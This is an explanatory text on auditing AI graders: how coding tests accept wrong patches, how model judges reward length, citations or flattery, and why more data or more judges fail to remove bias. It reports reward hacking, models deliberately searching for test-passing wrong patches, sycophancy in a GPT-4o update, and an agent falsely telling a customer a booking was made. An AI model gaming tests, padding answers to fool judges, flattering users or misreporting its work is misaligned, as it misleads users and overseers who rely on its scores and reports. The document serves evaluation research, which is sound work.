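Submitted work shows which errors systems have made so far. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) also asked which wrong answers the tests would accept if a model went looking for them.

Rajan gave a model the issue, the tests and part of the reference solution for each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan compared the passing patches with the reference, mostly by running both on the same inputs, and counted a task if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

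When Claude Sonnet 4 did the searching, 11 tasks (22.4%) counted. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the searcher as well as on the tests. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue states, the figures fell to 8.2% and 21.8%. The tasks were the first in the dataset and came from only two projects, so they were not a random sample.

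Comparing passing patches with the reference kept correct fixes from being counted as wrong work. Claude Sonnet 4 had found a passing patch for 14 tasks, but for three of them it had written the correct fix. When Rajan hid the reference from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it.

Rajan found only modest evidence that weak tests explain high scores. Across 134 public submissions, systems solved tasks 28.6 points more often if Claude Sonnet 5.5 could exploit them, compared with other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of this gap disappeared when the comparison accounted for whether Sonnet could pass a task at all.

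Rajan also examined work that other developers had used for training. They had trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, on 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent working through a task), and had kept only those whose patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the reference solutions:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes.
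- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes in the judgment of a reviewing model, which called another 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

A second model agreed about 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong, so the rate ranges from 6.4%, counting only patches both models called wrong, to 10.5%, counting patches either model called wrong. No person labelled the cases. The 873 exclude patches whose text matched the reference, about 7% of those Rajan could extract, so the share among all passing patches would be slightly lower.

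One of the wrong fixes loaded only 400 of a program's 589 language modules. Another removed two security checks from a login service. In 15 of the harmless differences, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Zhang and colleagues made a similar count for SWE-Gym, using passing patches from a small model. They counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong and another 37.3% were undetermined. The rule also misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the problem. Two of the researchers rechecked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one judged 10 of them wrong while the other judged 12 wrong.

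The studies counted different things:

| Study | Share | Counted among | What had to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 34.4% | 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks | The attempt fails a test that the reference passes and a model judges to be required |
| Yu and colleagues | 19.78% | 11,041 passing patches by 30 agents | The patch fails the strengthened tests |
| Rajan, search for wrong patches | 22.4% or 57.8% | 49 tasks | A model can find a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference |
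| Rajan, training data | 6.9% | 873 passing patches | The patch differs on a described case and a model judges it wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues | 26.1% | 1,854 distinct passing patches by one model | The patch breaks existing behaviour and two models judge it wrong |

The share of tasks that have accepted wrong work can be far higher than the share of passing attempts that are wrong. Suppose each of 100 tasks has 20 passing attempts, one of them wrong. Every task has accepted wrong work, but only 5% of the passing attempts are wrong.

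The rejection rate also depends heavily on the audit method. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS rejected 19.78% of passing patches and TestJack rejected 7.6%, though they checked different submissions. Yao and colleagues then ran SWE-ABS on the 2,931 passing attempts from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It rejected 8.5% of them, while TestJack's full audit rejected 43.2%.

For DeepSWE, TestJack's rate is 43.5%, nearly fifty times Rajan's 0.9%. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by five leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong. It used a later version of the benchmark, different models, and only tasks that nobody had already fixed or excluded. However, 542 of its patches (40.3%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models agreed in classifying 47 of these as wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, found 20 harmless and left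 15 unsettled.

The two audits therefore seem to disagree mainly about which differences are errors. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound, and TestJack's figure depends on a model's reading of each task. A reliable rate for DeepSWE would require engineers to judge a sample of the disputed cases.

### When the new tests are wrong

A reviewer who adds tests to catch false passes can create false fails. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference solution. In one task, the fix stops pytest, a testing tool, from crashing when it displays binary data. The reference solution cuts the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit, although the issue doesn't mention one.

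Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this figure is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

They corrected the faulty tests before reporting their main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. Those tasks, about a tenth of the set, produced almost a quarter of the rejections. Some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

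Their leading example is also debatable. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. 25 patches failed the new test because they can't handle a password stored as a number. The reference solution can, but this isn't a requirement in the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it.

Reusing a test on other attempts can spread its mistakes. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of TestJack that audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It cost 84.6% less than the full audit and found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted. But the full audit had also refuted only 49.2% of the 1,863 attempts that the cheaper version refuted.

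Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions, which affected 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. In one, a log display needed a setting to record whether it was following the newest entry, but the instructions didn't say what the setting meant when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 attempts chose one sensible meaning and the reference solution used the other, so a test based on the reference failed them all. When a new test rejects everything except the reference, the task description is the first thing to check.

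To avoid rejecting correct work, Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it accepted every patch they hadn't labelled a false pass. The 493 tests they kept caught only about a quarter of the false passes.

Models also write many tests that don't work. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would make the grader reject known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. The ones Rajan examined had faults such as a wrong file path or an expected result opposite to the documented behaviour.

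Asking another model whether a test works is a poor substitute for running it. Rajan had a model judge which tests would block the wrong patches, and could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code. Thirty were wrong, because 14 of the tests rejected the reference solution and 16 accepted both the reference solution and the wrong patch. In one run, the model judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

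Eight tasks is a small sample, but the remedy is simple enough to use everywhere. A new test should pass on the reference and fail on the wrong work, and both runs should be recorded. Testers should also confirm that the patch was applied. One of Rajan's own scripts skipped the parts of a patch that didn't fit and ran the tests anyway, without reporting an error.

With these checks, model-written tests can be very useful. Rajan later got working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B.

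### Testing the grader with deliberately wrong work

Rajan also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to search for wrong patches that pass SWE-Bench Pro V2, the benchmark that Dan and colleagues had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing. The model found such patches for 23 of 100 sampled tasks, and Rajan confirmed that each was wrong by writing a new test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. One of them added a security option that blocked only the two arguments that appear in the tests. For another 35 tasks, the model found a passing patch that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong.

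This shows that many weak tests remained after the repairs. It doesn't mean that 23% of the benchmark's passes are wrong, since the model was searching for bad answers.

You can look for false passes in graders that check numbers or tables by damaging correct outputs and grading the results, which doesn't require a model to write anything. Rajan damaged the reference outputs for 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, in known ways such as shuffling rows or multiplying values. The graders for 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong output. Four graders accepted values that were further off than the task's stated precision allows. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, and accepted tables that were missing the locations the task required.

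In a separate test, an AI agent had up to an hour per task to fool the same benchmark's graders, and it failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Yet four of those tasks had graders that accepted damaged outputs, so an agent's failure to fool a grader doesn't show that the grader is sound. Rajan fixed four of the five faulty graders. The fifth accepts a map whose values are all 1.34 times too large, and a specialist must decide how much error is acceptable before it can be fixed.

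## Test whether a judge rewards features unrelated to quality

Damaging a correct output shows whether a grader notices a change that matters. A judge, which is a grader that gives an opinion, also needs to be tested with changes only to how an answer looks or sounds, because these may shift its verdict. The judge may be a person choosing between two answers, a language model, or a model applying a rubric (a written list of criteria). If longer or more confident answers get better marks for the same content, a developer can raise the score by changing the writing alone.

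### How the test works

The test compares the judge's verdicts on two versions of the same answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the condition that an unbiased judge should meet. Let s(x) be the score of an answer x, and let T be an edit that changes the presentation but keeps the facts and the reasoning. Then, on average, the score should stay the same:

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

The tester doesn't need to know how good the answer really is. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

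score = true quality + bias + noise

Both versions have the same true quality, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The noise averages out over many pairs, which leaves the bias the edit introduced.

In practice the test has five steps:

1. Choose one feature, such as length, and collect real answers, some right and some wrong.
2. Edit each answer so that only this feature changes, and check a sample of the edits by hand.
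3. Grade each original twice and each edited version once.
4. Count the verdicts that changed after the edit, and subtract the number that changed when the judge simply graded the original again.
5. Grade a reply with no content, to find the score that the judge gives for nothing.

A judge that compares two answers side by side should see each pair in both orders, since it may favour whichever comes first.

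Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. A longer version may add useful information, and a more confident one may drop a justified warning, so a different verdict could be correct. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used a language model to add invented citations or professional formatting to wrong answers, then checked 50 examples of each kind by hand. Citations and formatting also make an answer longer. To limit differences in length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) discards pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one.

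Agreement with the user needs two separate tests. The first adds "You're right to ask" to an answer, which changes only the tone and shouldn't affect the judge's verdict. The second changes the answer to agree with a user's false claim, which makes it wrong, so the judge should mark it down.

A tester can check for length bias without editing any answers by using a set of comparisons whose right answers are known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures the bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is right. This is quick, but a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions could also produce a gap.

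### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company uses a model to answer questions about its timesheet, which accepts durations such as "1h30m". A user asks why the timesheet won't accept "1h30". Here are three possible replies:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | The 30 has no unit. Enter "1h30m". |
| Padded | Thanks for getting in touch. Correct durations keep your timesheet accurate. The 30 has no unit. Enter "1h30m". We hope this helps. |
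| Content-free | Thanks for getting in touch. Correct durations keep your timesheet accurate. Checking the format usually solves the problem. We hope this helps. |

The tester collects 200 questions, each with one correct and one wrong reply, and a model judge passes or fails every reply. All of these results are invented:

| Replies | Plain | Plain, graded again | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 correct | 170 pass | 168 pass | 182 pass |
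| 200 wrong | 40 pass | 42 pass | 76 pass |

Padding raises the pass rate of the wrong replies from 20% to 38%. Suppose that 48 of them went from fail to pass and 12 went the other way. That makes 60 changed verdicts, compared with, say, 16 when the judge graded the plain replies again. The padding therefore changed about 44 verdicts (22%) beyond chance. The standard error of the 18-point rise is

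√(60 − 36²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.7 points

so the rise is probably between 11 and 25 points.

A system that answers 60% of questions correctly would score 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 20% = 59% with plain replies. With padded replies, it would score 0.6 × 91% + 0.4 × 38% = 69.8% without getting any more questions right. To reach that score with plain replies, it would have to answer about 77% correctly.

Finally, suppose the judge passes 24 of 200 content-free replies. A system that gave only such replies would score 12% without helping anyone, so a score near 12% is no evidence of capability. Researchers have found that content-free replies can score well with some model judges, especially replies written to confuse the judge about its instructions. It is therefore worth testing a deliberately manipulative reply as well as a bland one.

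### Newer judges may punish what older ones rewarded

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran this kind of test on two model judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Each comparison had a better and a worse answer, and the researchers added a feature to one of them. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of verdicts for that answer.

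| Feature added | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median of the 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, on the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −1 |
| Padding, on the better answer | +9 | −4 | −12 |
| Invented citation, on the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −22 |
| Invented citation, on the better answer | +6 | −14 | −36 |
| Emotional tone, on the worse answer | +5 | 0 | −1 |
| Emotional tone, on the better answer | −16 | −61 | −68 |

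Model judges are usually described as favoring long answers with citations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo does. The 2026 judges have the opposite bias, even though every judge had instructions to ignore length. A team that asks its model for longer answers because it expects judges to favor them may now lower its score.

The table also shows why the feature has to be added to both better and worse answers. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges rose from 67% to 89% when an invented citation was added to the worse answer, but fell to 31% when it was added to the better one. Testing only the worse answers would have made the judges look better than they were.

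Some of these reactions may be reasonable. The citations were fake, and some were implausible, so a judge might be right to distrust them. The emotional versions included a maths answer that opened with a question about whether things had to be spelled out, which many users would dislike too. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear.

Repeating the original comparisons clearly changed the estimated effect of answer order for the less consistent judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts. But it also changed about 9% when given the same comparison again, so the order accounts for only about 6 points. The same calculation gives 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

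### Length on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, is the best-known example of length bias. It gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but didn't control for length, because human judges had shown a similar preference for longer answers.

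In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit a judge's preference for longer answers. They asked the same models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

To adjust for length, they fitted a regression that predicts each verdict from three terms:

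P(win) = logistic(model + length difference + instruction)

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The model term reflects how good the model is overall, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

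| Model | Win rate, concise → detailed | After adjustment, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |

The adjustment worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo, but for the older GPT-4 it only shrank the gap between concise and detailed answers from 13.8 to 12.2 points. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

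The ranking also changed. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Several open models with long answers fell. Dubois and colleagues think these models may have exploited the length bias, since their developers could have used AlpacaEval as a target.

After the adjustment, the correlation between the judge's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the adjusted judge is closer to human voters, but voters have their own preferences about style. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

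### Judges that grade their own answers

Model judges may also favour their own answers. On AlpacaEval, Mistral Large won 32.7% of its comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and 45.5% when it judged itself.

Self-preference probably explains only part of that rise. Claude 3 Opus also scored higher with Mistral Large as the judge, at 47.5% compared with 40.4% from GPT-4 Turbo. The bias didn't change the ranking of the five models that Dubois and colleagues compared, which was the same under all three judges.

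Edited pairs can't easily test whether a judge favors its own model's answers, because the judge may be reacting to the overall writing style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that answers from two models may also differ in quality, so a judge that prefers its own model's answers may be right. A better test is to have people grade the same answers, then check whether the judge scores answers higher than the human graders do, and by a larger margin for its own model than for others. Using a second model as the comparison is a weaker check, because it may share the bias.

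### Style on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2024 many observers found the ranking odd, because the small model GPT-4o-mini was near the top and Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed after a statistical adjustment for answer length and markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists.

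Refusals were another explanation for the odd results, besides style. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes reading individual comparisons between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, but Claude also refused slightly too many requests, which gave voters who wanted an answer a good reason to prefer GPT-4o-mini.

People can also overlook errors in well-written answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and models. Answers with factual errors received higher ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

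Llama 4 shows what can happen when a developer tunes a model to please voters. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score that put it in second place, but the score belonged to an experimental chat version, not the model that developers could download. LMArena, which ran the Arena, said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model's answers were often long, chatty and full of emoji.

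LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. The two versions may have differed in ways other than style, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone. But anyone who chose the downloadable version because of the announced score was relying on a result for a different version.

Adjusting scores for length and markdown does not account for a model's tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) describes how LMArena extended its adjustment to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

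### Agreement and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI then reported that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, especially when people rate a reply before acting on it.

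The usual checks before release didn't stop the update. Offline tests looked good, and users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and gave more weight to the positive results. A paired test could have helped. For example, testers could describe the same weak business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the model's advice.

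### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a formula that rewarded only surface features, namely the number of citations, legal terms and words. The formula involved no judgment that could be biased, but the experiment shows what happens when no part of a score measures "true quality".

They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions before and after training:

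| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among responses with an answer line | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell because many responses had no answer line after training. Only about 35 still had one, too few to show whether the model's legal reasoning had improved or declined.

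The length limit may explain much of this. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model had to put its answer at the end. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so most responses reached it and may have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens. They trained it only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

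A small bonus for correctness might not have fixed the reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 points for a short correct answer to score as well. Requiring the answer first and capping the reward for length would be easier changes.

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect this kind of empty polish. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training, but it depended so heavily on length that it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

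### Rubrics that credit fluent failures

A judge may give credit for a confident description of work that never happened, even when it uses a rubric that lists what to look for instead of just choosing the better answer. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 62 records of an agent handling customer requests. The final state of the database showed that 52 of the attempts had failed.

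A small model judge with a general rubric passed 9 of the 52 failures. In one of them, the booking system returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer it had made the booking.

Quinn and colleagues then used other records with known outcomes to revise the rubric, adding criteria such as whether the agent had actually carried out the request. With the revised rubric, the same judge passed 6 failures, a third fewer than before. This is a small improvement on a small sample. With either rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 successful attempts. Under the general rubric, it passed successes (20%) only slightly more often than failures (17%).

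A judge sometimes lacks the evidence it needs. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replies that the passages it found don't give the cost. Given only this careful reply, the judge found no error in three attempts. It flagged the reply once it was also given the passages, one of which included a price range.

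On another set of tasks, showing three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing gives 50%.

A rubric can also leave out what makes an answer bad. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using rubric scores from a fairly accurate judge as the reward. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. Using the rubric, they picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they picked the original model's on 78.4%.

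The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and included more incorrect claims.

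The judges without the rubric may also have been biased, since recent models tend to mark down padding. That could explain part of their preference for the original model. But they also rated the trained model 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale for factual correctness, so length was probably not the only problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at how judges misapply a rubric. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had credited a criterion that all three leading models rejected:

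- In 36.0% the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, a timesheet reply might explain the missing unit without giving the correct entry.
- In 34.6% the judge credited something that the answer had left unsaid.
- In 29.4% the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point.

A weaker training judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a stronger one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting "explains the problem and gives the correct entry" into two criteria may therefore help with either judge.

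### When style is part of the capability

One objection is that users care about how a model says something as well as what it says, as LMSYS points out. A list of steps can be much easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a judge that ignored this would miss something useful.

Whether a feature belongs to the capability depends on what users need to do with the answer. In the timesheet example, the company could check whether people enter the duration correctly after reading each version. If the padded reply doesn't help them, its extra length isn't part of the capability. The same kind of question can settle other cases:

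| Feature | Belongs to the capability when | Doesn't when |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The extra text answers something the user needs to know | It repeats the question or fills space |
| Formatting | It helps the user find or follow the answer | It appears as stray symbols, or only looks organised |
| Confidence | Confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones | The tone is the same whether the answer is right or wrong |
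| Citations | The source exists and supports the claim | The source is invented or irrelevant |
| Agreement | The user is right | The user is wrong |

It is best to decide whether a feature counts as part of quality before seeing which system would benefit. If it does count, it should have its own criterion, so that a friendly tone, for example, can't make up for a wrong answer.

A judge can also give a legitimate feature too much weight. In a small check for *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The people seem to have liked the formatting a little, so the judges erred by favouring it far more strongly. A larger group of people might give a different figure.

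### What adjustment fixes and what it leaves

A statistical adjustment removes the average effect of a measured feature on scores. This helps compare systems that differ in that feature, and it needs no new grading. It also makes the simplest way to inflate scores, asking the model to write more, much less effective.

The adjustment can remove real quality along with the bias. Longer answers may win partly because they are more complete, and answers with positive sentiment may tend to be better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their sentiment adjustment, which relies on existing votes rather than edited pairs. Paired tests can help separate bias from quality because both answers in a pair have the same content.

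Developers can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before adjustment to 25.9% after it. The researchers then changed the regression to attribute poor results to the model first. This lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, which was still above the unadjusted rate.

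Even ordinary changes in length can affect a judge's scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's adjusted AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length specified in the instructions.

Adjusting for style doesn't correct the judge's mistakes about content. In the timesheet example, a perfect adjustment for padding would only lower the pass rate of wrong replies from 38% back to 20%. Estimating the true score also requires the judge's error rates on replies that people have checked.

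## Why more data does not remove a grader's bias

Teams that distrust a score often collect more data, such as extra test items, repeated runs, scores from a panel of judges or more user ratings. All of these reduce random error, but they don't remove errors that the grader makes in the same direction every time.

### The expected score

Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share of a system's work that is right. Let s be the chance that right work passes, and f the false-pass rate, the chance that wrong work passes. Then:

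expected score = θ·s + (1 − θ)·f

Subtracting the true rate leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − θ)·f − θ·(1 − s)

The first term is the incorrect work that passes, the second is the correct work that fails, and neither depends on the number of items.

Suppose a system gets 40% of its tasks right, and the grader passes 95% of right work and 20% of wrong work. The expected score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50%, which is 10 points too high. Wrong work that passes adds 12 points, and right work that fails takes away 2.

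The same grader can also make a system look worse than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias changes sign at a true rate of f / (f + 1 − s), which here is 80%. The grader overrates systems below that rate and underrates systems above it.

### More items

This is what happens to the 50% score as the test grows:

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 50% | Chance that such an interval contains the true 40% |
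|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 40.2% to 59.8% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 46.9% to 53.1% | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49.0% to 51.0% | Almost zero |

The interval from a small test is often wide enough to include the true rate, but adding items narrows it around the wrong number. In simulations with 1,000 items, Lee and colleagues found that the ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

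More items can still help compare two systems. If s and f are the same for both, the expected gap in their scores is (s − f) times the true gap. Systems that are right 40% and 50% of the time would score 50% and 57.5%. The grader shrinks the gap but keeps the order, and a larger test makes the order clearer.

That reasoning fails if the grader's error rates differ between the things being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then counted unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another. These counts are small, and a statistical test didn't rule out equal error rates.

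In a larger check on 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed that a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. With the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may be wrong too. But scoring more questions the same way would only have made the 9.3-point estimate more precise, without removing any bias in the scorer.

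### Repeated runs

Repeated grading helps only if the judge's mistakes vary between runs. Suppose the judge passes 20% of wrong replies. If every wrong reply has an independent 20% chance of passing in each run, a majority vote over five runs cuts the false-pass rate to about 6%. If the judge always passes the same fifth of the wrong replies, the rate stays at 20%. Voting can also make a mistake more likely, since a wrong reply that passes in 60% of single runs will win a majority of five about 68% of the time.

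A consistent judge can still be wrong often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges on essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already rated. One judge, Perplexity's Decider, gave identical verdicts when it repeated about a tenth of the work a few minutes later, but its main version matched the human labels on only 41% to 80% of items, depending on the dataset.

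### More judges

People use a panel of model judges in the hope that different models make different mistakes, which a vote would cancel. Before such panels became common, developers tried the same idea in training by combining the scores of several reward models, which predict the ratings people would give. This gave some protection against errors peculiar to one model, but not against errors that all the models had learned from the same human ratings.

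*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

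When a judge's own answers serve as the answer key, errors it shares with a model distort that model's score. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because the judge accepts the wrong answers it would have given. Judges also underrate stronger models. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. One system gets all of those right plus another 5% of the set, and a better system gets them right plus another 10%. The judge agrees with the first system on 95% of the questions and with the better one on only 90%, so it ranks the better system lower.

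Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

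The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the judges' output made almost no difference, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The more stable ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. A less stable one closed about 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

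Some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations, since Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and people often disagreed. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), while independent errors would have produced about 50%. Using more reasoning effort or more expensive models gave similar results.

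The rubric that all the judges read may be part of the cause. On essays by language learners, the human raters used the top two levels for 36% of their ratings, while Jev and the three language models used them for at most about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the rubric left out. If so, stating those conventions would help more than adding judges. The rubric can't be the whole explanation, though, because one version of the Decider read the same text and matched the labels about as well as the human raters matched one another.

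Panels are still useful for finding doubtful items. In Kohli's experiment, the majority verdict was right on 90.9% of the items where all the judges agreed but only 63.1% of the others, so a team with a few hours of expert time could start with the disagreements. It should also check a random sample of the unanimous items to catch errors that all the judges share.

### More ratings from the same people

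Human raters can share a preference too. Suppose that on some questions one answer is more accurate and the other is friendlier, and each rater has a 40% chance of choosing the accurate one. If the raters choose independently, the chance that a majority picks the accurate answer falls from 35% with three raters to 15% with 25 and 2% with 101.

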